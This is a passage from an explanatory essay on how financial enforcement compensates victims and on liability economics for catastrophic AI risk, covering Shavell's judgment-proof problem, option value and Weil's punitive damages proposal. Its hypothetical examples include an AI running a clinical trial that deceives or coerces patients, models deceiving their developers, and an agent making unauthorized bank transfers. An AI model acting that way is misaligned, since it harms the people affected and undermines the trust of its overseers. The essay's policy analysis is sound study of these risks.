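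If FINRA's staff intend to recommend charges, the broker has 30 days to respond. He can then settle or defend himself before a hearing panel, which usually consists of a professional hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine him, order him to repay the $20,000, and suspend or bar him. He can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court.

The client can also seek the money herself. Brokerage contracts generally require clients to take disputes to arbitration, and most such cases go to a forum that FINRA runs. The arbitrators can award damages even if FINRA never disciplines the broker.

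Some brokers and firms never pay the arbitration awards that investors win against them. The Public Investors Advocate Bar Association, whose members represent investors, found that about a third of the awards investors won in 2013 went unpaid, or about a quarter of the money awarded. These figures exclude settlements, which account for most cases in which investors are paid. FINRA can suspend a broker who ignores an award, but suspension is little threat to a broker who has left the industry or a firm that has closed. No national fund compensates investors whose awards go unpaid.

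FINRA imposed about $88 million in fines in 2023 and ordered $7.5 million in restitution. Fines do not go to victims. A single case can change both totals greatly. In 2021, FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest fine at the time, and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million in restitution.

### What the SEC orders and what investors receive

The table gives the SEC's results for four fiscal years, which end on September 30. The figures come from Bracewell.

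| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement actions | 784 | 583 | 456 | 348 |
| Disgorgement and interest ordered | $3.4 billion | $6.1 billion | $1.4 billion (adjusted) | $752 million |
| Civil penalties ordered | $1.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $1.3 billion (adjusted) | $343 million |
| Money returned to investors | $930 million | $345 million | $262 million | $731 million |

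Without the adjustment, the 2025 orders came to $17.9 billion. Of this, $14.9 billion came from one case that the SEC filed in 2009, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The case concerned Robert Allen Stanford's Ponzi scheme, which used new investors' money to pay earlier ones. The SEC's adjustment also removes disgorgement that it counts as already satisfied by orders in other cases, such as when a criminal court has ordered the same person to surrender the same money. The 2026 figures include $235 million of such disgorgement. Excluding it, the SEC ordered $517 million in disgorgement and interest and $860 million in total, as WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) also calculates.

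The SEC returned $731 million to more than 250,000 investors, an average of less than $3,000 each. The total was almost three times as much as in 2025, even though the SEC brought fewer cases and ordered smaller payments. This can happen because the money investors receive in one year often comes from cases that ended years before.

Over the four years, the SEC ordered about $11.6 billion in disgorgement and interest and returned about $2.3 billion, or 20 cents per dollar ordered. That ratio makes the SEC look worse than it is because about $4 billion of the 2024 orders concerned Terraform Labs, a bankrupt cryptocurrency company whose remaining assets were to go to creditors and investors through the bankruptcy court. Without Terraform, the ratio is about 30 cents per dollar. Victims may also recover money through private lawsuits and criminal cases, which the SEC's figures do not include.

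### Disgorgement without a loss

Courts have awarded the SEC disgorgement of wrongdoers' profits since the 1970s, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Decides SEC May Obtain Disgorgement Without Showing Investor Loss* (2026), and in the past decade the Supreme Court has ruled on its limits.

A married couple raised nearly $27 million from foreign investors for a cancer treatment center in California that they never built. A lower court ordered them to give up almost all of the money, a remedy called disgorgement. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the Supreme Court held that disgorgement may not exceed the wrongdoer's net profit and that courts must award it for victims.

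The first limit can prevent investors from recovering all their money. If a promoter raises $10 million for a clinic, spends $4 million on real medical equipment and keeps $6 million, the SEC can recover $6 million as disgorgement. If the equipment proves worthless, the investors still lose $4 million. But the ruling lets courts refuse to deduct the costs of a business that was fraudulent from the start.

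Sripetch based his appeal on the second limit. He argued that without proof that investors had lost money, there were no victims for whom a court could award disgorgement. The federal appeals court in New York had accepted this reasoning in another case, while those in Boston and San Francisco had rejected it.

On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Sripetch. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that traditional principles of equity "do not require a showing of pecuniary loss" before a court orders someone to give up unjust profits (quoted in Cadigan, Shah and Skey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*). An investor can be a victim if the wrongdoer has interfered with a legally protected interest, according to DLA Piper (2026). For example, a promoter might illegally sell unregistered shares at $5 and make $1 million. Even if the shares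 rise to $6 and every buyer profits, the SEC can now seek the $1 million without proving a loss.

The ruling makes disgorgement easier to obtain but does not by itself help victims. Justice Clarence Thomas, who agreed with the result, compared the $6.1 billion in disgorgement that the SEC obtained in 2024 with the $345 million it returned. He found it hard to see this as "anything other than a fines regime". The Terraform case and the delay between orders and payments weaken the comparison. But his point matters legally, because defendants may be entitled to a jury if disgorgement is a fine. The Court left that question open, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Supreme Court Confirms SEC Can Obtain Disgorgement Without Proving Investor Loss* (2026).

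### Funds that pay when a firm fails

Customers of a bankrupt brokerage or bank may not have to rely on its remaining assets. Congress created the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) in 1970 to protect customers of failed brokerages. Brokerages fund it through annual charges. If a brokerage fails and customers' shares or cash are missing, SIPC can provide up to $500,000 per customer, including at most $250,000 for cash.

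SIPC replaces missing property, but it does not compensate for a bad investment. If a customer's account should contain 100 shares and the brokerage has stolen them, SIPC helps recover the shares or their value. Someone who bought a penny stock from Sripetch still has the shares, so SIPC owes nothing even if they are worthless. It also owes nothing to the retired client whose broker misled her about a fund.

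The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each insured bank, for each type of account ownership. If a bank fails, a depositor with $300,000 in a savings account there usually has access to $250,000 within a few days, often because another bank has taken over her account. For the other $50,000, she has a claim against the failed bank's assets and may wait years to recover part of it. Regulators can make exceptions, as they did when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. They protected all its deposits to prevent runs on other banks, and later charged the banking industry for the cost.

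Like an insurance pool, the FDIC's fund works best when failures are few and unrelated. At the end of 2024 it held $137 billion, about 1.3% of the deposits it insured. So many banks failed during the financial crisis that the fund had a deficit of almost $21 billion by the end of 2009. The FDIC made the surviving banks pay three years of premiums in advance, and insured depositors lost nothing. The FDIC could protect them because most banks had survived and the government backed the insurance.

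### What "94%" and "119%" mean in Madoff and FTX

Bernard Madoff ran the largest Ponzi scheme in history. When it collapsed in December 2008, his customers' statements showed about $65 billion, almost all of it invented. The customers had deposited far less, and their claims for lost cash came to less than $20 billion.

A court-appointed trustee, working with SIPC, recovered more than $14 billion for people who had accounts with Madoff's firm. The Justice Department ran a separate fund, which also compensated people who had invested through intermediaries. The department said that by its last payment in December 2024, the fund had paid $4.3 billion to nearly 41,000 victims, who had recovered almost 94% of their losses from all sources.

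That percentage is a share of the cash a victim put in, minus any cash taken out. Suppose someone invested $1 million in 1990, withdrew nothing and saw $5 million on her final statement. At 94%, she would recover $940,000, which is 19% of what she thought she had. If she had earned 4% a year elsewhere, she would have had about $2 million by 2008. She may also have waited up to 16 years for the last of the money.

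Courts had good reason to ignore customers' final account statements, because Madoff had made up the profits on them. Paying one customer's imaginary gains would have used up another customer's deposit. For the same reason, the trustee sued customers who had withdrawn more than they put in. The largest recovery came from the estate of one such investor, Jeffry Picower, which returned $7.2 billion. Madoff had spent some of the money, but most had gone to other customers, and the trustee could recover it from them.

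The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. In October 2024, a judge approved a bankruptcy plan that would pay most creditors with claims of up to $50,000 about 119% of what they were owed. The plan valued claims at their dollar value on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, when cryptocurrency prices were very low. A customer with one bitcoin had a claim of $16,871 and would therefore receive about $20,000. By October 2024, a bitcoin cost more than $60,000, so the payment would have bought only about a third of one.

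FTX's customers also benefited from a lucky investment, which victims of other frauds should not expect. The company had bought a stake in Anthropic for $500 million, and its bankruptcy managers sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion.

A recovery percentage is useful only with the amount it refers to and the date of that amount. The figures of 94% for Madoff's victims and 119% for FTX's customers do not show that the victims nearly broke even or that the customers made a profit. Reporting them is not dishonest, however, since a dollar baseline has advantages for a court that must treat thousands of creditors alike.

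### What repayment depends on

Even these imperfect recoveries depended on conditions that other kinds of harm may not meet. One is that the victims had lost money, which is easy to value. An investor who buys shares for $10,000 and sells them for $1,000 has lost $9,000. The loss from an AI agent's unauthorized bank transfer is just as easy to value. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that a lump is harmless and the cancer spreads, a court can award damages, but the money won't restore the patient's health.

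Compensation also depends on victims surviving and being found. Brokerages know their customers' names and addresses, which helped the SEC pay 250,000 people in a year. Job applicants rejected by a faulty AI system may never learn that they have a claim.

After losses occur, records have to show who lost what. Madoff's trustee used decades of bank records and customer statements to work out how much each person had put in and taken out. FTX's records were so poor that its new managers had to reconstruct much of what had happened, partly from public records of cryptocurrency transfers. They could afford this because FTX still had billions of dollars in assets. An AI developer may have logs of what people asked a model on its own servers, but it has none for a model that a user downloads and runs on a private computer.

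Victims can be repaid only if someone is able to pay. In the Madoff case, most of the stolen money had gone to other people, and the trustee could recover it from them. An AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down a factory destroys output without making anyone richer by the same amount, so there may be no comparable profits to recover. Repayment then depends on the wealth of whoever is liable, or on a fund like SIPC's or the FDIC's.

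Finally, regulators need many cases, most of them small, to learn which rules work. FINRA reviews about 70,000 advertisements and other communications from its members each year and sends up to 9,000 notices asking for changes. Even Madoff's fraud was small enough for the financial system to survive. In response, the SEC tightened its rules in 2009 for investment advisers who have custody of clients' assets, and some of them must now undergo surprise checks by independent accountants. WilmerHale reports that the SEC is still bringing cases under its custody rule. Regulators may learn in the same way from ordinary errors by AI systems, but they would learn from a mass-casualty accident only after people had died.

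### What the SEC can require of AI companies

The SEC already applies this kind of enforcement to AI. In 2024 it accused two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, of misleading people about how they used AI. They agreed to pay a combined $400,000, according to Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026). The SEC did not need new rules to punish such exaggeration, which is a familiar kind of misconduct.

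By late 2026 the SEC was paying more attention to how AI companies describe their finances. A sell-off in technology shares in the last week of October erased more than $1 trillion in market value (National Law Review, 2026). On October 30, David Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement director, said in an interview that his main concern was whether companies were making "accurate disclosures about material information" so that investors knew what they were buying (Reuters, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*).

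Investors were particularly worried about circular deals. In Gesmer Updegrove's example, a technology company invests $5 billion in an AI startup, which spends $4 billion of it on the company's computing services. The technology company can then report $4 billion in revenue that it indirectly funded. The deal may be legal and the accounting correct, but investors who do not know where the money came from may overestimate demand for the company's services.

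Securities law requires the company to tell investors about important risks like this one, but does not require it to avoid them. As Gesmer Updegrove points out, the SEC does not decide whether a company is spending too much on data centers, and companies are free to take enormous financial risks.

The same distinction applies to safety. Suppose a publicly traded AI developer tells investors that outside experts have tested whether its new model can help make biological weapons. If no such test took place and the claim is important to investors, the SEC can act against the false statement. If the developer instead admits that it skipped the test and accurately describes the risks to its business, it may have met its duties under securities law, even though the model is just as dangerous.

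Honest disclosure can still make a company safer. Investors who learn that a developer skipped the test may sell their shares or press its managers to carry it out. They have a reason to do so if an accident would cost the company a lot of money, but less reason if most of the cost would fall on other people.

Securities law also limits who gets compensated. Suppose the model helps criminals shut down a chain of hospitals, causing $2 billion in damage, and the developer's shares lose $500 million in value because it had hidden the risk. Shareholders who bought at the inflated price may recover some of their losses. The hospitals and their patients would have to sue under other laws, because the developer's false statements to investors did not cause their harm.

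## Where the threat of paying afterwards stops working

If criminals use an AI model to shut down a chain of hospitals, the hospitals may be able to sue the developer for their $2 billion in damage. That prospect gives the developer a reason to prevent the attack. Prevention matters more as the possible harm grows, since money can repair less of it. But the prospect of a lawsuit deters less as the harm grows, because no firm can pay more than it has.

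### What a careless firm expects to pay

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that potential offenders compare the gain from an offense with the punishment, multiplied by their chance of receiving it. The same reasoning applies to accidents. Suppose a firm with assets w causes harm H, and the probability that it will be held liable is q. If courts award victims exactly what they lost, the firm's expected payment is

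expected payment per accident = q × min(H, w)

where min(H, w) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. A firm that cares only about money will take enough care if this amount equals H. If the amount is lower, the firm will skip some precautions that would prevent more harm than they cost.

Earlier writers often treated the chance of escaping a lawsuit and the inability to pay as one problem. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate them in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, because higher damages can correct only the first. For example, a trucking company with $10 million in assets sometimes leaks a chemical that does $1 million of damage, and the neighbors can trace the leak to the company only half the time. The company therefore expects to pay only $500,000 per leak. Courts could correct this by awarding $2 million whenever the neighbors win. That would not work if the company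 had only $300,000, because it could not pay even the original $1 million.

An AI developer may be certain to face a lawsuit and still have too little to lose. Imagine a developer worth $50 billion whose model could cause a disaster that costs other people $1 trillion. Courts would definitely hold it liable, so q is 1. For $100 million, it can buy a precaution that cuts the chance of the disaster from 0.3% to 0.2%, or 0.1 percentage points:

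value to society = 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

value to the developer = 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million

Society would gain ten times what the precaution costs, but the developer would gain only half of what it costs, so the developer declines it. On financial grounds alone, the developer would pay for the precaution only if it had at least $100 billion to lose.

### The judgment-proof problem

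Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages a court could order. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that creates $100,000 in liability like one that creates $30,000. Such people take too little care and take up dangerous activities too readily. In one of his examples, a utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the utility can lose only its $100 million.

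The calculation for the AI developer assumed strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American courts more often apply the negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell shows that the negligence rule can make a judgment-proof firm more careful:

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
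| Strict liability | 0.3% × $50 billion = $150 million | $100 million + 0.2% × $50 billion = $200 million |
| Negligence | 0.3% × $50 billion = $150 million | $100 million |

Under strict liability, the developer saves $50 million by skipping the precaution, whereas under negligence it saves $50 million by taking it, because a careful developer owes nothing even if the disaster happens. A negligence rule works only if the court knows that the precaution was worth taking. It also fails for a poorer firm. A developer worth $20 billion would face an expected payment of $60 million without the precaution, so it would skip the precaution rather than spend $100 million on it.

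*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) describes another weakness of the negligence rule, which is that it allows too much activity. Even with the precaution, the model has a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected harm of $2 billion. A developer that takes the precaution pays none of this. If releasing the model would earn the developer $500 million and benefit nobody else, the developer will still release it.

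Some frontier developers are worth far more than $50 billion. In October 2026 Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to a New York Times report cited in an opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive news outlet. The owners of a $2 trillion company would have a lot to lose from a $1 trillion disaster, so they would value the precaution at $1 billion and buy it.

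The disaster's victims might still get little compensation. A technology company's valuation mostly reflects the profits investors expect it to make, and the disaster could destroy those expectations long before a court ruled. Anthropic had also reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80% of it under contracts it could not cancel, so victims might have to compete with its suppliers for whatever was left. A high valuation can still give owners a strong reason to prevent a disaster, even if the company could never pay for the damage.

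Even $2 trillion is small compared with the worst possible harms. If courts valued each life at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use, a company worth $2 trillion could pay for 200,000 deaths. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that once a company is past bankruptcy, additional harm makes no difference to its finances. A precaution that would reduce the death toll from one million to 500,000 would save this company no money.

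Trout doubts that greater liability would make developers much more careful at this scale. He expects that raising a liability cap far above $200 billion would mainly lead them to scale back their activity, because he thinks extra liability does little to increase spending on safety against very rare disasters. He offers no measurements to support this. If a model's expected harm exceeds its benefits, scaling back may be the right outcome.

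The threat of paying afterwards also works only if a developer's owners recognize the danger. Suppose they believe the precaution would cut the chance of disaster by only 0.01 percentage points, a tenth of the true figure. They will value it at $100 million, no more than it costs, even if their company is worth $2 trillion. Trout suspects that the most successful developers underestimate the risks most, since caution would have slowed them down. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025), he adds that firms may count on a government bailout, which further reduces what they expect a disaster to cost them.

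Shavell reviews several remedies for the judgment-proof problem, including criminal penalties, compulsory insurance and minimum asset requirements. A minimum asset requirement can keep out firms that society would want to see operate. In his example, a chemical plant might cause several million dollars in losses, but an accident is so unlikely that the expected loss is about $100,000. Requiring the owner to have $2 million in assets would exclude someone who would gladly pay the $100,000. He examines this drawback further in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005).

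### Choosing between lawsuits and rules in advance

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that help determine whether society should control a risk through lawsuits after an accident or rules before it.

The first is who knows more about the risk. A factory owner usually knows better than an official what a new safety guard would cost and how many injuries it would prevent. Liability lets the owner use that knowledge, while an official who lacks it may demand the wrong guard. But sometimes the government knows more, for example about the long-term effects of a chemical on workers' health.

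The next two factors are a firm's ability to pay and its chance of escaping a lawsuit, which are w and q in the earlier formula. The fourth is administrative cost. Lawsuits cost nothing until someone is hurt, while regulators must also pay to inspect factories that would never have had an accident. But if a factory's smoke harms a million people a little, one rule on chimneys is much cheaper than a million lawsuits.

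The table applies these factors to four risks.

| | Brokerage fraud | Oil spill | Engineered pathogen | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk best | The broker | Usually the operator | The people who make it | Usually the developer, though its knowledge is incomplete |
| Can they pay? | Often | A major oil company can, but a small shipowner cannot | No | For everyday errors, but not for the worst disasters |
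| Can they escape a lawsuit? | Sometimes, though records usually identify the broker | Rarely, if the spill is large | Often | Rarely for a chatbot's error, more easily for an attack by an unknown user |
| Cheaper approach | Lawsuits or arbitration for individual losses | Both have a role | Rules in advance | Lawsuits for small errors, rules for a few powerful models |

Liability works fairly well for brokerage fraud, although some brokers never pay the awards against them. How well it works for oil spills depends largely on who spilled the oil. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, BP paid more than $60 billion and survived. A company that owns a single tanker could not pay even a small fraction of that. In 1990, the year after the Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska, Congress combined liability with safety rules. It required shipowners to prove that they could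 pay for a spill up to a set limit, and it required new oil tankers to have double hulls.

Engineered pathogens meet almost none of the conditions that liability needs to work. The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five Americans, show how hard it can be to find the person responsible for even a small biological attack. The FBI took almost seven years to settle on its main suspect, a government scientist, and he died before prosecutors could charge him. A lawsuit against him would have recovered very little. The United States therefore requires laboratories to register before they work with the most dangerous pathogens.

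The factors favour liability for some harms from AI and regulation for others. If a company's customer service model invents a refund, the customer knows whom to sue and the company can pay. A hospital that suffers a cyberattack may never learn whether the attackers used AI, let alone whose. Developers know their own models better than officials do, which is a reason to rely on liability, but a government may know more about the weapons that a model could help someone build. Inspecting every frontier developer would also cost relatively little, because there are so few.

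Shavell concludes that governments are broadly right to leave most ordinary accidents to the courts and to regulate serious dangers to health and the environment directly. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), he finds that using both liability and regulation is generally best. Regulators don't know enough to set exactly the right standard for every firm, but a minimum standard restrains firms that have little to fear from a lawsuit. The threat of liability can then lead wealthier firms to go beyond the minimum.

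### When a choice cannot be undone

Courts may underestimate irreversible harm even when the firm responsible can pay. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell notes that damages for a death tend to depend on the victim's lost earnings, so courts may award little for the death of a child or a retired person. If a court awards $200,000 for a life that society values at $10 million, the firm pays for only 2% of the harm. Shavell's solution is to add a fine. The firm would compensate the family for its financial loss and pay the other $9.8 million to the government.

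Irreversibility also affects when people should make a decision. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies choices such as whether to develop a piece of wild land. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the model with two periods, now and later. People can leave the land alone now and still develop it later, but they cannot restore it once they have developed it.

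Suppose a government can dam a valley today or decide in ten years. Building today would bring an extra $10 million over those ten years. After that, the dam will be worth $120 million. The undammed valley will be worth $200 million if its plants turn out to have medical uses and $20 million if they do not, and both outcomes are equally likely. The undammed valley is therefore worth $110 million on average, less than the dam.

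An official who looks only at these averages will build today and expect $130 million. If she waits, she will know what the plants are worth before she has to choose. Half the time she will keep a valley worth $200 million, and half the time she will build a dam worth $120 million, so she can expect $160 million. The value of keeping the choice open, which economists call option value or quasi-option value, is

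option value = (0.5 × $200 million + 0.5 × $120 million) − $120 million = $40 million

The $120 million at the end is the most she could expect from the later period if she had to choose before learning about the plants. Waiting costs $10 million in lost benefits and gains $40 million, so she should wait. Fisher shows that option value is never negative and that it exists even for people who do not mind taking risks.

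AI developers face a similar choice when they decide how to release a model. If a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them and it cannot get the copies back. If it runs the model only on its own servers, it can withdraw the model if someone discovers a danger, or publish the weights later if nobody does. This option value is a reason to start with the servers, although publishing immediately might still be better if it helped researchers enough.

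But waiting is useful only if people learn something in the meantime. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's original result assumes that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Botanists, for example, can study the valley without a dam. But a company may discover some of an AI model's faults only after many people have used it. The company might then learn little by delaying all use, and more from a small release that it could reverse.

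The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the idea of option value in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) to argue that regulators should be willing to pay extra to keep their options open when a harm would be irreversible. He also argued that they should take catastrophic risks seriously even when they are unlikely. But he warned that precautions can themselves cause irreversible or catastrophic harm, so regulators have to compare the dangers of taking a precaution with the dangers of not taking it.

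Germany's decision to close its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident removed the risk of a reactor disaster, but coal plants supplied much of the missing electricity. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. Those deaths are as irreversible as deaths from radiation. Delaying AI could do similar harm. If a model would help researchers find a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year, a one-year delay would lead to 10,000 more deaths.

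Spending on a precaution can be irreversible too. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, gives the example of fishing fleets, which owners cannot easily convert to other uses. A government that orders power companies to replace their plants may later find out that the old ones were safe, but it cannot recover the money. Fisher shows that the environmental model has the same mathematical form as a model of a firm deciding whether to build a factory. Option value can therefore be an argument for delaying a technology or for delaying an expensive rule against it, depending on which would be harder to reverse.

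### When the expected harm has no limit

Comparing dangers on both sides requires an estimate of expected harm. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that this estimate may be infinite. His result, known as the dismal theorem, combines a fat tail with the assumption that losses hurt more as people get poorer. He thought fat tails were hard to avoid when scientists have limited data, because they cannot rule out extremes they have never observed.

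A common way to express the second assumption is to measure well-being as −1/c, where c is consumption and today's level is 1. If consumption falls to a tenth, well-being falls from −1 to −10, a loss of 9. If it falls to a hundredth, the loss is 99. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that consumption falls to a tenth, a 0.1% chance that it falls to a hundredth, a 0.01% chance that it falls to a thousandth, and so on. The expected loss is

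0.01 × 9 + 0.001 × 99 + 0.0001 × 999 + … = 0.09 + 0.099 + 0.0999 + …

Each term is slightly larger than the one before, so the total grows without limit. A society with these preferences would give up about 8% of its consumption to remove the first risk, 16% to remove the first two, and half to remove the first ten, even though the tenth has only a one in 100 billion chance of happening. It would give up almost all of its consumption to remove every risk.

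William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the loss of well-being grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If people put a finite value on even the worst outcome, the terms in the sum eventually shrink and the total is finite. He also pointed out that societies can learn about a danger and change course before the worst happens.

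Nordhaus is persuasive that regulators need not treat every conceivable catastrophe as infinitely bad. People accept tiny risks of death every day for modest benefits. But even a finite estimate of expected harm may depend heavily on the value analysts put on the worst outcome. If they count only the eight billion people alive today, at $10 million each, human extinction would cost $80 quadrillion. Including future generations could make the figure hundreds of times larger. Changing course is also easier when the climate warms over decades than when an engineered virus spreads in weeks.

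### Punitive damages for smaller incidents

A firm that could not pay for a disaster may still be able to pay a tax on the risk of causing one. Shavell describes a firm with $100,000 in assets and a 1% chance of causing $1 million in pollution damage. It could pay only a tenth of the damage, but it could easily pay a $10,000 tax equal to the expected harm. The $50 billion AI developer could likewise pay a $3 billion tax on its 0.3% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The $100 million precaution would cut that tax by $1 billion, so the developer would buy it.

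In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for compensation to be feasible. He therefore wants courts to make developers pay for that risk when a related but smaller accident happens. Courts would do this through punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation.

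Weil illustrates the idea with an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot find enough volunteers, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. Some of them get sick and sue. The developer presumably believed the system would behave honestly, and the incident shows that this belief was wrong. A more capable system with the same fault might have done far more damage.

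Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the punitive damages S that one plaintiff would receive:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is tied to the larger danger. It is 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the larger danger, and 0.2 if they reduce that danger by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure over all the compensable harms.

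In the $1 trillion example, N is $3 billion. Suppose the system has a 20% chance of deceiving patients in a trial and injuring 250 of them, each of whom would receive $2 million in compensation. The total would be $500 million, so the expected compensable harm CT is 20% of that, or $100 million. If all the injuries are equally connected with the larger danger, EP / EA is 1 and each patient receives

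S = $3 billion × ($2 million / $100 million) × 1 = $60 million

The 250 patients together receive $15 billion in punitive damages. There is only a 20% chance of this, so the developer expects to pay $3 billion, which equals N, the expected harm from the disaster. The precaution would reduce N to $2 billion and save the developer $1 billion on average, so it would again be worth buying.

The last part of the formula would shift money toward the most revealing cases. Suppose half the patients got sick because the system deceived them (EP = 1) and the other half because it miscalculated their dose (EP = 0.2). The average EP is 0.6, so each deceived patient would receive $100 million and each patient given the wrong dose would receive $20 million. A developer would have more reason to prevent deception than dosing errors.

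The result depends on how juries calculate CT. Weil defines it as expected harm, but he also says that estimating it means working out how much compensable harm the system has actually done. If jurors used the actual harm of $500 million, the patients would receive $3 billion in total instead of $15 billion. Because there is an 80% chance that no such incident happens, the developer would expect to pay only $600 million. If the chance of an incident were 5%, the precaution would save the developer just $50 million on average, and the developer would again decline to take it.

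The proposal also depends on smaller incidents that resemble the disaster. Incidents in which a model deceives patients may give useful warning of models that deceive their developers, but if a model helps a terrorist design a virus, there might be no warning, because the first incident could be the pandemic. Developers could also avoid the smaller incidents without reducing the danger. A developer might stop selling its model to hospitals, where mistakes lead to lawsuits, but keep using it to build more powerful models. Weil, in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, concedes that liability could encourage companies to eliminate such warnings without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He relies on EP to counter this, but the formula cannot make a developer pay damages if it never harms a plaintiff.

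Courts would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. Weil suggests that organizations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous behavior, could help. For each way a model might cause a disaster, they would estimate the chance that the model is capable of it and the chance that it would do it if it could. If these are 10% and 1% and the harm is $1 trillion, this possibility adds $1 billion to N. An expert who thinks each chance is ten times smaller would add only $10 million.

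Weil accepts that there may be no single correct number. He would let juries choose any figure that a reasonable person could have reached when the developer trained or released the model, without letting them raise it because of the accident they are judging. This would keep juries from relying on hindsight, but developers could still face awards that easily differ a hundredfold.

The larger the danger, the more likely the developer is to be judgment-proof again. If the chance of the $1 trillion disaster were 3% instead of 0.3%, the patients' punitive damages would come to $150 billion, three times what the developer is worth. Weil says that a system with a one in a million chance of causing human extinction should cost its developer a millionth of the loss from extinction. If that loss is valued at $80 quadrillion, the developer would owe $80 billion, which is also more than it is worth.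 Compulsory insurance could help with some of these sums, but not all.

American law would have to change before courts could do this. Weil acknowledges that victims generally have to prove negligence and that current law greatly limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The patients in the example would receive 30 times their compensation.

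*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) responds to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see lawsuits mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI. Weil's case is strongest where regulators know too little to write good rules, since developers would have to look for the best precautions themselves. But the punitive damages he proposes require a jury to estimate the danger, which may be harder than deciding whether a developer should have run a particular test. The proposal seems most useful for dangers that cause frequent smaller accidents, and least useful for an engineered pandemic.

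### The argument against AI share offerings

In October 2026, the limits of paying afterwards became part of a debate about whether frontier AI developers should sell shares to the public. Anthropic was preparing an offering that could raise more than $100 billion. Its draft prospectus warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Reuters. The writer in Common Dreams argued that Congress should postpone this and other frontier developers' offerings until it had set up licensing and independent safety testing.

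The writer considers shareholders' limited liability fair only if other people have some protection from the harm a company does. If a chemical plant explodes, its neighbors may collect from its insurance, from a bond (money the company has set aside or guaranteed in advance) or from a compensation fund. All of these assume that someone can pay for the harm after it happens. The writer says this is impossible for a catastrophic or existential harm, so only rules that apply beforehand would work.

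The claim that no one could pay for the damage afterwards is correct for extinction but too broad for catastrophes in general, since governments and reinsurers can pay for many of them. The threat of having to pay can also prevent harm that money could not repair. The writer's own plan would still require developers to have insurance and compensation funds "scaled to plausible harms".

The article's point about computing contracts is stronger. If Anthropic's commitments were spread evenly over ten years, it would owe about $41 billion a year under contracts it could not cancel, even if it paused its work for safety reasons. Public shareholders would see that cost every quarter, while most of the benefit of a pause would go to other people. The writer therefore wants licenses to include a power, which no contract can override, to halt training or release. Under current law, the SEC can delay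 a share offering but cannot block it because the business is dangerous.

The writer also proposes making executives and directors personally liable, under civil and criminal law, if they certify a model as safe without due care. Their savings would compensate few victims of a large disaster, but the fear of losing those savings could still make them more careful. Shavell similarly argues that prison can deter people whose assets are too small for damages to matter. Prosecutors would still have to prove that a director acted without due care, which would be difficult while experts disagree about what tests a model should pass before release.

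## How financial regulation limits losses before they occur

Shavell's minimum asset requirement, which keeps a firm out of a risky business unless it has enough to lose, is long established in banking. A bank must hold capital even if it has never lost money or misled a customer. Larger banks also face stress tests, and the largest must plan for their own failure.

### How a bank absorbs a loss

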